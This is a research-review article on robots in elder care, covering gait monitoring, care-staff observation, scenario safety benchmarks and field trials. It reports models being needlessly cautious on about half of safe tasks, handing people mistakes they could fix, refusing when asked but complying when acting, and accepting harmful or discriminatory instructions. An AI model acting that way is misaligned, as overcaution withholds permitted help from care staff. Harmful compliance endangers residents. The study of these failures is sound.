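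In *Motor Behavior Changes Are Predictive of Acute Events in Skilled Nursing*, researchers used radio-frequency tags to track 51 residents in three long-term care facilities for up to a year, looking for sudden changes in movement before falls, delirium (a rapid onset of confusion) and pneumonia. Gait speed very rarely changed suddenly before these events. The researchers also measured how long and how far residents walked and how long they walked without a break, so the useful warnings presumably came from those measures. For example, a resident who is becoming ill may walk to the dining room at her usual speed and then stay in her chair all afternoon.

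This is a problem for a robot that relies on speed alone, though it doesn't refute the Missouri results. The tag study looked for sudden changes, and a loss of 0.1 centimetres a second per week is gradual. Its residents were also in nursing care, while the Missouri falls study followed people in independent living.

It isn't clear which gait measure works best. Among the TARGET participants, neither average speed nor its variability differed significantly between those who had fallen in the past year and those who hadn't. The fallers' foot movements varied more in acceleration, but the study compared so many measures that this difference could be due to chance. *Timed Up and Go and Six-Minute Walking Tests with Wearable Inertial Sensor* found variability more useful. It followed 73 nursing-home residents for six months and predicted who would fall. The Timed Up and Go, in which a person stands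 up from a chair, walks a short distance, returns and sits down, classified 68 percent of them correctly. Adding gait variability from a six-minute walk raised this to 76 percent, or about six more residents.

Both studies compare people with each other. Average speed may not distinguish fallers from other people well, but it may still be a good way to tell that Mrs Jones's gait has changed.

### A robot that runs the tests

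Civit, Andriella and colleagues tested whether a robot could lead older people through standard mobility tests and measure the results (*Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots*, 2026). Over six months, 81 people with an average age of 75 came to the physiotherapy laboratory of a hospital in Barcelona. They included hospital patients, nursing-home residents and people who attended a day centre.

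The robot was a Temi, a wheeled base with a touchscreen. It explained each test by voice, with a picture or video. People held their balance in three foot positions, walked four metres, stood up from a chair five times, and did the Timed Up and Go test. A camera beside the walkway tracked 38 points on the body, and a separate computer calculated the results because the robot lacked the computing power.

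The researchers compared the results with those of an occupational therapist with a stopwatch and a walkway mat that records footsteps. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement:

| Measure | Compared with | Agreement | Average difference (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to walk 4 metres | Walkway mat | 0.98 | 0.43 s (0.25) |
| Speed of left strides | Walkway mat | 0.94 | 7.2 cm/s (9.5) |
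| Right step length | Walkway mat | 0.93 | 1.3 cm (5.0) |
| Left step length | Walkway mat | 0.84 | 6.5 cm (4.7) |
| Time for five chair stands | Therapist | 0.94 | 1.3 s (1.3) |
| Standing balance score | Therapist | 0.39 | |

The left leg was harder to measure because the right one sometimes hid it from the camera.

The high values are good enough for comparing people with each other, but they are less useful for judging whether a change in one person can be detected, because this kind of agreement score is high whenever people differ from each other much more than the two instruments do. The last column is more important for a personal baseline. A constant error does no harm, because it affects the baseline and today's reading equally, but an error that varies makes real changes harder to see.

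The error in the speed of left strides has a standard deviation of 9.5 centimetres a second, nearly twice Mrs Jones's daily spread of 5. If all of this error varied from walk to walk, her readings would have a spread of √(5² + 9.5²), or 10.7. Her bad morning would then be 1.0 standard deviation below her baseline instead of 2.2.

Timing the four metres works better. Mrs Jones takes 7.3 seconds, so an error of a quarter of a second changes her speed by about 2 centimetres a second, and her bad morning is still 2.0 standard deviations below her baseline. For someone who walks at 1 metre a second, the same error changes the speed by about 6 centimetres a second. Some errors, such as those caused by a person's build, probably stay the same for that person and would cancel out in a comparison with their own baseline. Civit and colleagues measured each person in a single session, so their study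 can't show how much of the error would cancel out.

The clinical scores are too coarse to replace a baseline. Anyone who walks the four metres in under 4.82 seconds gets the full 4 points. Mr Smith would score 4 on both his usual mornings and his bad one, when he takes 4.4 seconds.

The robot did worst on the balance test. A chair stood next to each person for safety, and 20 of the 81 people held on to it. The therapist counted that as a fail, but the robot didn't detect it and moved on to the next test. This would be a serious weakness in Mrs Jones's case, because reaching for furniture is one of the clearest signs that a person feels unsteady. The robot also registered losses of balance that hadn't happened, often when people wore dark trousers or skirts.

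The therapist had to step in for 17 people, about one in five. Five of them started walking during the standing test, possibly because the therapist had described all the tests beforehand. Two couldn't hear the robot well, and two lost count of their chair stands. One person who had recently had a stroke and another with dementia needed a therapist with them throughout. Everyone in the study had to be able to give informed consent, so nursing home residents would probably need a therapist's help more often. Civit and colleagues say that staff should supervise the robot until further tests confirm that it is safe.

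The results are impressive for a robot that worked with real patients. But a corridor has no camera at a right angle to the walker and no marks on the floor, and Mrs Jones won't press a start button before walking to lunch.

### Vision-language models judging a walk

A robot could also give a video of the walk to a vision-language model and ask whether it looks normal. But Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *BioGait-VLM*, point out that models that assess gait from video often learn features of the surroundings instead of the walk, and then do badly in new places. Their own model therefore also receives the joints' 3D positions. In a blinded study, experts found its assessments more clinically plausible with this information.

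General language models also have trouble with measurements instead of video. In *MotionDecipher* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 wrote gait reports from the motion signals of 120 people. On BERTScore, which rates how close two texts are in meaning, they scored 0.78 and 0.71, while the specialised system scored above 0.90. The general models could use the medical terms but had trouble combining exact figures, such as the angle of an ankle, with a description of the movement. Newer versions of both models have since come out and may well do better.

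Both studies have a model assess or describe a gait. Mrs Jones's robot needs to detect whether her gait has changed, and no one seems to have published a test in which a model is given a person's earlier walks alongside today's. The robot can compare walking speeds by subtraction, without a language model. A model may be more useful for reading the care notes and finding that she started a new medicine on Tuesday.

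### What nursing assistants notice

The people who help residents wash and dress often notice an illness early. *Nursing assistants detect behavior changes in nursing home residents* (2000) tested this with a checklist. For four weeks, 23 nursing assistants in a nursing home recorded changes in 74 residents. Their notes about signs of illness came an average of five days before anything appeared in the medical chart. The comparison was with the chart, so vital signs such as temperature and pulse might already have changed without anyone writing it down. The study therefore doesn't prove that aides notice illness before vital signs change, although people sometimes cite such results as proof.

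Huffman's *Tips from Other Journals* lists the five items on the final checklist: weakness, agitation or nervousness, a complaint by the resident, whether the resident ate the usual amount, and whether they said hello or smiled at the nursing assistant. The last item depends on the person, because not smiling is uninformative if the resident never smiles.

The checklist identified 53 percent of acute illnesses and was negative for 93 percent of residents who stayed well. If 6 of 60 residents were going to fall ill within a week, it would flag about three of them and miss the other three. It would also flag about four of the 54 who stayed well. That is a good result for a checklist of five questions.

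Illness in old age often lacks the usual symptoms. Monias and Boockvar explain in *Atypical presentation of disease in long-term care patients* that even an infection or a surgical emergency may cause only weakness, confusion or a general feeling of being unwell. An unsteady walk could therefore be the first sign of an illness unrelated to the legs.

Tingström, Milberg and colleagues (2015), in *Nursing assistants*, built a checklist for infections from what Swedish nursing assistants said they noticed. One group of signs was headed "He/She is not as usual". The assistants had to record changes from the resident's habitual condition because many residents had the signs all the time. Pain, for instance, was habitual for 62 percent.

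Over a year, assistants, nurses or doctors suspected an infection 388 times among 204 residents. Two physicians later judged that 49 percent of these cases were infections, 31 percent were possible infections and 20 percent were not infections. The assistants had noticed weakness or apathy in 91 percent of the confirmed infections that Tingström and colleagues analysed, but also in 88 percent of the false suspicions. Weakness was therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it did little to show whether the cause was an infection. A combination of temperature, breathing symptoms and general signs of illness classified 61 percent of cases correctly into the three groups, compared with 51 percent if every case had been called an infection.

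The assistants also filled in the checklist for only 43 percent of the suspected infections, although it took a minute or two. Staff may find a shorter form easier. *Financial and Work-flow Benefits of Reducing Avoidable Hospitalizations of Nursing Home Residents* describes one called Stop and Watch, which nursing assistants fill in quickly and leave on the nurse's desk. Advanced practice nurses said it saved the assistants from telling several people the same thing.

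Interviews suggest how staff recognise such changes. In *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people*, many UK care home staff said that carers with no clinical training were best placed to notice them because they spent the most time with residents. Some residents had their own warning signs, such as a flushed face or a painful neck. Experienced aides in *Critical nursing and health care aide behaviors* could tell day-to-day variation in a resident's walking from the start of a final decline. They made the same distinction as the one between 0.54 and 0.44 in Mrs Jones's case, but without timing the resident's walk.

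The review *Recognising and responding to acute deterioration in care home residents* found six studies in which staff relied on knowing residents and their "baseline norms", often along with gut feeling. This is consistent with the tacit knowledge described earlier, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because people remember the times when their gut feeling was right. The nursing assistants' checklist is more convincing because the researchers counted the misses.

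### Measuring, interpreting and deciding

A speed of 0.44 metres a second is a measurement. Working out why Mrs Jones is slow requires other information, most of which a gait sensor can't collect:

| What the robot needs | Where it could get it | How it could change the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Her baseline | Several weeks of earlier walks | Shows whether today is unusual for her |
| Recent illness or changes in medicine | The care record or a nurse | A new sleeping pill could make her unsteady |
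| Footwear | Its camera | Loose slippers may shorten her strides |
| Walking aid | Its camera or a caregiver | She may be slower with a frame than with a stick |
| Someone to tell | The staff rota | A warning is useless if nobody receives it |

Researchers already record some of this. *High Specificity of Single Inertial Sensor-Supplemented Timed Up and Go Test* noted each nursing-home resident's medicines, walking aid and history of fractures and disease before measuring their gait. A robot would have to keep this information up to date and might need separate baselines for walking with a walking frame and with a stick. It would also have to recognise who is walking, or it could add a visiting daughter's brisk walk to Mrs Jones's record.

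A change in gait can be a problem even when there is an explanation for it. If a new sleeping pill has made Mrs Jones unsteady, she can still fall, and a nurse may want to change the dose.

Combining several signs can help more than measuring one of them very precisely. Suppose Mrs Jones is becoming ill on one morning in 100, and that illness lowers her average speed to 0.44. A reading below her limit of 0.45 then has a 58 percent chance when she is ill and a 2.3 percent chance when she is well. After such a reading, the chance that she is ill is

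(0.01 × 0.58) / (0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.023) = 0.20

so the alarm would still be false four times out of five. Now suppose a nursing assistant's checklist is positive as well. Illness makes this 7.6 times as likely (53 percent against 7 percent), which raises the chance that she is ill to about two in three. This somewhat overstates the effect, because weakness is on the checklist and also slows people down. Still, a smile that didn't come at breakfast could be worth more to the robot than a better camera.

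The robot should choose its response according to how much harm a mistake would do, as it should when deciding whether to ask a question. A quick question to a caregiver is much less disruptive than an emergency call, so the robot can ask about smaller changes in gait. At 2 standard deviations, it could ask whether Mrs Jones seems all right, which would mean 1.4 needless questions a day across 60 residents. It could save urgent calls for larger changes or for several signs at once. If it stores the answers, it can learn that she is always slow after a bad night.

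The robot should respond to some signs without waiting for a statistical comparison. If one side of her body suddenly becomes weak, she may be having a stroke, and the robot should call for help even if her speed is normal. If she is about to fall, it should help her sit down before making any comparison.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality teaches nursing-home staff that they need to know a resident's normal condition before they can assess a change. A robot on its first day has no earlier walks to compare with. It should let Mrs Jones sit down again, then ask the nearest caregiver whether she always walks like this.

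## Scenario tests of household and care judgement

A robot that has noticed Mrs Jones's slow walk still has to choose between walking on with her, letting her sit down and fetching a nurse. Researchers can test choices like this without a robot by giving a model a written or pictured situation, having it pick or describe an action, and comparing its answer with people's judgements or with a safety rule. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), for example, a vision-language model received a scene, some context and an instruction, judged whether the instruction was desirable, and was scored on how closely its judgements matched people's. In some runs it also received a "constitution", a set of rules like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

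Scenario tests can cover fires and poisonings that nobody could safely stage, but they need an answer key, and some household choices have no single correct answer.

### When two reasonable values conflict

Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, deliberately chose situations without a single right answer. In one, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor so that nobody slips, or it could try to comfort her.

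AI models produced nearly all the material for the RobotValues test. Each scenario started from a real respondent to the World Values Survey, such as a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who works part time. A language model received these details, a room and a time of day, and wrote a situation. For each situation, a model wrote 17 possible actions, each meant to favour a different value, such as privacy, honesty or efficiency. It also wrote how everyone affected might react to each action, and used those reactions to name the value each action favoured most. An image model then drew the scene from the robot's point of view.

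GPT-5.4 mini checked each stage with yes-or-no questions. One researcher then looked through the remaining 10,073 images in about 30 hours, roughly 11 seconds each. The final set has 8,707 of the 16,000 original scenarios, with about seven actions each.

Two of the researchers also labelled about 100 samples from each stage to check how well GPT-5.4 mini had done. For scenarios, its average F-score was 0.88 on the separate questions but only 0.68 on the overall decision to keep or drop one, so it probably kept some poor scenarios or dropped some good ones. The two researchers settled on one label for each sample, so the study doesn't report how often people disagreed. The researchers also didn't ask people what they would want the robot to do, and a language model generated the crying woman's reactions. RobotValues can therefore show which values a model favours, but not whether people would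 approve.

Han and colleagues tested ten small, openly available models that roboticists use. They left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so the results may not apply to the strongest current planners. Each model first chose whichever action it considered most appropriate. From these choices, the researchers estimated a worth *w* for each value, so that

chance of choosing value A over value B = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

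If safety had a worth of 3 and privacy a worth of 1, the model would choose the safe action over the one that protects privacy 75 percent of the time. Safety and accommodating people's behaviour consistently scored high, while privacy and safeguarding sensitive information scored low for most of the models.

These scores don't show how a model handles the conflict between safety and independence, which care staff often mention. The main results sort actions under ten household norms, and independence isn't one of them. One action in the collection is labelled "gentle deference to support elderly independence", so it has to go under another norm, perhaps accommodation. A high accommodation score could therefore mean that a model lets an 85-year-old carry her own tray, or only that it waits until after her nap to vacuum.

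The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time when this was the value they already favoured, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when the two conflicted. The average in these conflicts was about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent or so expected from random choices. Even when a model could correctly name the value behind an action, its success rate in these conflicts never exceeded 30 percent. A family that told a robot using such a model to put privacy first might see no difference if the model favoured another value.

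Training one small model on part of RobotValues raised its success rate in conflicts from 18 to 78 percent on scenarios left out of the training. Its accuracy on a separate test of written answers rose only from 48.0 to 53.5 percent, so much of the larger gain may come from learning how RobotValues labels actions.

### Physical hazards

Many physical hazards do have a right response. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planner designs on 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones in a simulated home. With GPT-4 as the language model, the most cautious design refused only 10 percent of detailed hazardous instructions, such as "Break the Vase".

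The planners that refused some instructions did so more often when the instruction stated the harm. One set of four instructions ranges from the abstract "Causing harm to property" to the concrete task of putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on, which can make them explode. Across such sets, one design refused 63 percent of the most abstract instructions and 10 percent of the most concrete. This is a weakness in a household robot because people ask for specific actions rather than for the harm those actions could cause.

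A planner can also avoid causing harm because it plans too poorly to complete a hazardous task. Yin and colleagues estimated how often this happened by comparing hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar length. If a planner completes 70 percent of the safe tasks it accepts but only 56 percent of the hazardous ones, they count the 14-point difference as deliberate avoidance. In every design, poor planning prevented more harm than refusal and deliberate avoidance combined.

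Yin and colleagues' finding that changing the language model made little difference to safety looks out of date. In *SafeMind* (2025), one of the same designs running on GPT-4o refused 37 percent of detailed hazardous tasks, compared with none in the original test with GPT-4.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), bases its scenarios on injury reports from US emergency departments. One report describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Five people answered the questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped questions on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the doubtful cases, which need the most judgement.

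GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3 percent of the written scenarios. They were less accurate at predicting whether an action would reduce the danger, and the best score was 74 percent. Their accuracy also fell when they watched videos instead of reading, by 40 percent for GPT-5 and 27 percent for Claude. In another part of the test, the models had to respect a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum weight, when pointing to objects in a picture. Even the best model broke the limits in 38.6 percent of cases.

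Google has since added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and restarted it once the area was clear.

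The most useful recent scores come from Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, because their test gives a robot more choices than obeying or refusing. It can also ask a clarifying question or go ahead with precautions. In tasks that show a sequence of images, it can try to fix its own mistake or call a person. To get a task fully right, a model has to choose the right kind of response, identify the risk and propose a workable action. These are some of the results for the 1,092 tasks that show only one image:

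| Model | Fully right | Safe tasks it didn't simply carry out | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions | Harmful requests it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 49.2% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 47.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 37.3% | 1.9% | 64.7% | 18.0% |

The strongest models almost never accept a harmful request, but they are needlessly cautious in nearly half of the safe tasks. The small Qwen model is less cautious but accepts more harmful requests. Claude also asked a person to handle 22 percent of the mistakes it could have fixed itself. In a care facility, that would further interrupt staff who already get too many alerts.

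People agreed with the answer key much more often than the models did. When three further experts labelled 320 of the tasks, their majority choice of response matched the key in 94 percent of single-image tasks, compared with 73 percent for Claude. The models also had trouble turning a correct judgement into a plan. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra failed to propose workable ones 27 percent of the time even after it had chosen the right response and identified the risk.

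### Hazards that depend on the person

An exposed blade is dangerous to anyone. Other hazards exist only for one person or in one room, as in these invented cases:

| Situation | What general household knowledge suggests | What the robot doesn't know | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident asks for a glass of water | Bring it | She needs thickened drinks | Bring her a thickened drink |
| A man asks for a snack | Offer him a biscuit from the open packet | He is allergic to nuts | Read the ingredients first |
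| A thin tube lies across the floor | Coil it up and put it away | It carries a resident's oxygen | Leave it connected, drive round it and tell a caregiver |

Suppose 3 of a facility's 60 residents need thickened drinks. A robot that brings plain water to everyone who asks is right for 57 of them. That is 95 percent, an excellent score on any of the tests above, but the robot is wrong for all 3 residents who need thickened drinks. A better language model wouldn't help, because it would have no basis for treating two residents differently if they looked alike and asked for water in the same words. Refusing water to everyone would be wrong for the other 57. Even a modest model could get all 60 right if it had the relevant line from each care record.

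To decide about the snack, the robot needs to know the ingredients, which it can read on the packet, and the man's allergy, which it can't see. RobotValues includes an action whose purpose is "protecting a labeled-allergy-sensitive item", but there the label makes the allergy information visible. Han and colleagues told their scenario-writing models to make each dilemma understandable from a single picture, and not to let it depend only on private memories or preferences. This is sensible for a test that uses pictures, but it rules out cases like the glass of water.

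The oxygen tube is partly visible. If the robot can see that it leads to a resident's nose, general knowledge may be enough to recognize it. If the resident is in the next room, the robot could mistake the tube for clutter. Knowing that this resident uses oxygen would also help with other requests, such as lighting a candle in her room, because the robot could combine that fact with the general knowledge that oxygen makes fires burn faster.

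Current models are good at asking when something is obviously missing. In *EmbodiSafety*'s image sequences, GPT-6 Astra chose to ask in 92 percent of the cases that called for a clarifying question. But a request like "a glass of water, please" is clear, and the rule of asking when a mistake would do more harm than asking doesn't help a robot that has no reason to suspect a serious mistake. It would be safer for the robot to always look up a person's record before giving them food or drink, however ordinary the request seems.

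A scenario test could measure this by presenting each situation twice, with and without the personal fact, and giving credit only if the model's answer changes when it should. Cui and colleagues already do something similar with instructions. Most of their single images appear with several requests, so a model can't do well by giving the same response to every request about a picture.

Personal information can also make a model's judgement worse. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) told language models about people's personal characteristics, such as disability, nationality or religion, in tasks that included home assistance and rescue. The models called "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "able-bodied" people. In a separate safety test, every model approved dangerous or unlawful instructions, some of which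 involved taking away people's mobility aids.

These models are old, and the best current ones rarely accept harmful requests in *EmbodiSafety*. But that test covers physical hazards and harmful intentions rather than discrimination, so it doesn't show whether they still have the bias. A robot may need to know that a resident can't speak, so that it waits for her to point or type, but this shouldn't affect whether it believes her. One precaution is to give the planner only the facts a task requires, such as a note about swallowing when the robot fetches a drink, instead of the resident's whole file.

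### Who fell?

A robot also needs to judge what to repeat. Later in Stegner and colleagues' invented scene about the delayed shower, the waiting resident has heard that there was an emergency and asks who had the accident. The robot may know who fell, but it must not tell her. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts sharing such information.

The resident needs to know that her shower will be late, so the robot should still answer her. It could give her the new time and add that it doesn't discuss other residents. It should give the same answer on days when nobody has fallen, because if it refuses only after a fall, residents will soon learn that a refusal means someone has fallen.

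Stegner and colleagues considered labelling each piece of information with who may see it, but thought this would be too much work for caregivers and too complicated for residents. They suggest setting permissions by role instead. A resident might see an anonymized version of the robot's schedule, with details only for tasks that involve them, while caregivers see everything.

Roles are a good starting point, but they don't settle every case. "Relative" is too broad, because a daughter may have a right to hear about her mother's fall but not about a neighbour's. The mother may also have asked staff not to worry her daughter. In a small facility, an anonymous schedule may still reveal who was helped. If it shows that the robot helped after a fall at two o'clock and one chair is empty at dinner, everyone at the table can work out who fell. A caregiver may be entitled to an answer when a visitor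 beside her isn't, so the robot also has to consider who else can hear.

Permissions also go out of date. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that people rarely give consent once and for all, because residents' cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. Someone would have to review what each resident has agreed to, and decide who can agree for a resident who no longer understands the question.

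Leaving all this to the language model's discretion would be unwise. The small models in RobotValues tended to rank privacy low, and when told to put one value first, they complied no more often than chance if they preferred another. Ordinary software can enforce the rule more reliably by withholding the name. If the program that talks to residents receives only the new shower time, it can't reveal who fell, however someone asks. It also can't tell the fallen woman's husband where she is, so it should fetch a caregiver when he asks.

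In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, every group wanted the robot to tailor its conversation to the resident but keep personal information from third parties. A bystander and a relative suggested that it come up with topics on the spot instead of drawing on the resident's life story. This would avoid some awkward moments, but it would also make conversation less personal, and the robot might not be a good companion.

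### Noticing a hazard without a prompt

The wording of a scenario test reveals that there is a decision to make, and sometimes it gives away much of the answer. When Cui and colleagues removed the pictures and left only the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 32.3 percent of the single-image tasks fully right, compared with 50.3 percent with both. A good score is therefore only partial evidence that a model can spot a hazard in a room. In a real home, a robot carrying towels down a corridor has to notice a tube on the floor without being asked about it.

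A model's answer to a question may also differ from what it does when it controls a robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) compared the two. The model recognised a hazard when the researchers asked whether to carry out an instruction, but went ahead when the control program prompted it only for the next movement. The study tested only one model on one robot, with 15 hazardous decisions in each condition, so even zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. But the gap fits Bhamidipaty and colleagues' finding that models which behaved well in writing often went wrong in a simulated kitchen.

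It also seems to vary a great deal between models. *LEASH* (2026) tested six models as robot planners and found that they caused harm in 9 to 77 percent of cases. It proposes a separate safety layer that checks the robot's decisions at three points. The study comparing asking with acting similarly suggests that the control program should ask the model whether an instruction is safe before the robot moves. Both are sensible and fairly easy to add to existing robots, but neither would prevent the error with the glass of water unless the check could also read the resident's care record.

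## Observation of robots working in homes and care facilities

A robot can look up whether a resident needs thickened drinks only if someone has given it access to the care record. In the homes and facilities where robots have worked, people did a great deal of this kind of preparation. They also corrected the robots' mistakes and handled the parts of the job that the robots couldn't do.

### Hobbit

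In 2015, researchers left a robot called Hobbit in older people's homes for about three weeks at a time, with no engineer present. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes these trials, which used five of the robots in 18 homes in Austria, Greece and Sweden. Most of the results cover 16 of the users, who were 75 to 89 years old and lived alone. Hobbit was 1.25 metres tall and had wheels, an arm, a touchscreen and a depth camera in its head. Its main purpose was to prevent falls and to call for help after one, but it could also fetch objects, deliver reminders, play music and lead exercises.

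The researchers chose homes that suited the robot and then changed them. They turned down homes with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or pets that roamed freely. In the homes they accepted, they removed loose carpets, mirrors, cables and some furniture, and laid ramps over thresholds. Setting up the robot and showing the user how it worked took two to four days. After that, users could phone a researcher at any hour, and technicians came to fix the more complicated faults.

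People also had to tell Hobbit most of what it needed to know:

| What Hobbit needed to know | How it found out |
|---|---|
| Where to go when someone called it | Each wireless call button stood for one place in the home |
| Where to look for objects | It had a list of stopping points with a good view of tables, shelves and cupboards |
| What an object looked like | The user put the object on a turntable and typed its name |
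| Appointments and medicines | A friend or relative could enter them in an online calendar |
| Whether the user was out or asleep | The user pressed a "break" button |

Hobbit did learn by itself where to look for the user. It recorded where it had seen them, and went to those places when it needed to find them again.

The break button was important because of Hobbit's safety patrol. If three hours passed without contact, the robot searched the home for the user and called out for up to 15 minutes. If nobody answered, it treated this as an emergency and phoned a relative or another contact. A user who went shopping without pressing the button could cause a false alarm.

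Bajones lists how many days each function failed or only partly worked. The robots were in use for 268 days in total:

| Function | Days it didn't work | Days it partly worked | Days it fully worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music and other audio | 18 | 15 | 235 |
| Coming to a call button | 28 | 48 | 192 |
| Driving to a chosen place | 24 | 61 | 183 |
| Following the user | 197 | 31 | 40 |
| Learning a new object | 29 | 211 | 28 |
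| Delivering reminders | 103 | 147 | 18 |
| Picking up an object from the floor | 167 | 87 | 14 |
| Bringing an object | 164 | 105 | 0 |

(The published counts for bringing an object add up to 269, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

Apart from playing music, Hobbit did best when it only had to drive to a fixed place. It did much worse when it had to recognise or grasp something, and even to give a reminder it first had to find the user. Bajones counts each partly working day as half a success, so the reported success rates are higher than the share of days on which a function worked properly. Picking up objects has a success rate of about a fifth by that method, but it worked properly on only 5 percent of days.

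Users also often didn't realise that they had to teach Hobbit an object before the robot could fetch it, and when they followed the teaching procedure, it often failed to store the object. This part of the trials is out of date. The robot in *HomeBody* made its own map of a kitchen, and a current vision-language model can recognise a pair of glasses without a turntable, although someone would still have to tell a modern Hobbit whose glasses they were.

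The robots also raised 555 emergency alerts on their own, about two per day of use, and users raised another 94. There were no real emergencies in the homes. The fall detector caused many of the false alerts, and others occurred during the exercise program, when the robot mistook some of the users' arm movements for its emergency gesture. A relative who received two false calls a day would probably stop answering within a week.

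In interviews, most users described Hobbit as working better than the log showed. For example, 16 of 18 said the call function worked well. Bajones warns that older people tend to praise the developers of a prototype and to blame themselves when it fails. This makes the users' criticisms more convincing. None of them felt that Hobbit had helped with anything they would have had difficulty doing alone, and none felt safer at home because of it. Most saw it as a toy rather than an aid, although many said it was fun to have around.

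Halfway through each trial, the researchers switched Hobbit to a more companionable style. It began to use people's names, which they liked. It also offered to return the favour whenever they helped it, which they soon found very annoying. Hobbit couldn't detect their annoyance, and its behaviour changed only because they complained to the researchers, who cut back the offers twice during the trials.

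### A caregiver keeps a robot going

Eight years later, a nursing home near Barcelona tried a Temi, the same model that led the mobility tests described earlier. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) observed the robot's first seven weeks, visiting about two days a week for five hours at a time. It worked in the dining hall, where it was supposed to announce meals, give the news and weather, join the music session and talk to residents.

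Two engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the hall. They marked where the robot could drive, entered seven reference points, and gave it a charging spot behind the caregivers' desk. Even small changes to the furniture could have disrupted its navigation, but this caused little trouble because the nursing home's residents had assigned seats and meals followed a fixed schedule. Few families have a routine regular enough to keep such a map accurate.

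The engineers returned only twice. One caregiver did most of the remaining work. She fixed glitches, encouraged residents to talk to the robot, rephrased their questions for it, and sometimes typed its replies from a distance. When she was busy with her other duties, the robot did very little. One morning she switched it on and left the room to see how it would manage. A few minutes later a colleague asked her over the walkie-talkie to turn it off because it was following someone around and ignoring commands.

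In a separate laboratory experiment, Bajones found that when a robot got stuck, the person who had last given it a command usually helped it. This may work in a private home, but in a care facility it adds to the work of staff whose time the robot was meant to save. The care home's robot also interfered with existing care. The woman who led the music session normally held residents' hands, but she had to stay beside the robot to operate it, so the home stopped using the robot in the session.

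Residents asked Temi questions such as "When will I be able to go back home?" It almost never answered them, and it sometimes responded to small talk as if the resident had asked for medical help. Temi's conversations were scripted. A current language model would be far better at chatting, but the question about going home would still be difficult. A good answer depends on the resident's health, her family and what staff have already told her, and someone who knows her might realise that she is lonely and isn't really asking when she can leave.

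By the end, the robot spent most of its time switched off at the back of the hall, and one resident thought it had been lost. This happened under fairly favourable conditions, since the home chose healthier residents for the trial and Ramirez-Nethersole often helped people use the robot during visits. A study of a single room can't show how often robots fall out of use elsewhere, but it gives an unusually clear account of the work that kept this one going.

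### When the operator is a daughter

Some robots in care facilities make no decisions of their own. A telepresence robot, for example, is a screen and camera on wheels that a person elsewhere drives during a video call. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 of these robots in five care homes in British Columbia, where relatives could use them to call residents with dementia without a staff member holding a tablet.

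During one visit, a resident said that the sunset outside her window was beautiful, and her daughter drove the robot to the window so that they could watch it together. In the same project, a relative joined an acupuncture session by robot, translated between the resident and the therapist, and explained the resident's condition. The relatives had decades of personal knowledge that the robots lacked, such as which language to speak and what would calm the resident down. This is probably the best use of remote operation in any of these studies, and it needed no artificial intelligence beyond obstacle avoidance.

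Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 employees at a hospital and four care homes for *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, and found that the robot needed help from staff. In the hospital, staff took it from the nursing station to the patient's room ten minutes before each call and brought it back afterwards. One of them said putting it in place took 30 seconds. In the care homes, the robots mostly stayed in residents' rooms, but relatives had trouble driving them back onto their chargers, so the next caller sometimes found the robot with a flat battery. Staff also found it quicker to carry the robot than to wait for it to reconnect to the Wi-Fi, though two women said the 7.3-kilogram robot was too heavy for them.

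Use of the robots depended heavily on a few enthusiasts. One employee estimated that 80 percent of colleagues at her care home didn't know how the robot worked, and a supervisor at another home worried about evenings and weekends, when the people who usually checked the robot there were off work. The researchers interviewed only staff who were already helping to introduce the robots, so the interviewees' generally positive view may not be typical. The two papers also come from the same Canadian project, so they don't independently confirm each other.

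Hung and colleagues report that one resident was sad when the project ended and the robot was removed, because he had liked "seeing people through him". Another didn't mind, since he could still phone his family. Removing a robot that has become part of someone's routine changes that person's life, so a facility should plan for the removal before the trial begins.

### Delivery robots and their stops

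A delivery robot needs less knowledge than Hobbit because people decide in advance where it should stop. Hung and colleagues also describe the Labrador Retriever, a robot that carries items around a home. Researchers demonstrated it to 33 older people, caregivers and service providers in Michigan and asked how they might use it. The participants liked the idea of setting up "bus stops" to suit their own homes and routines. They also noticed that somebody would have to program the route, prepare each item and put it on the robot. A person who can't get to the kitchen would need someone else to load the tray.

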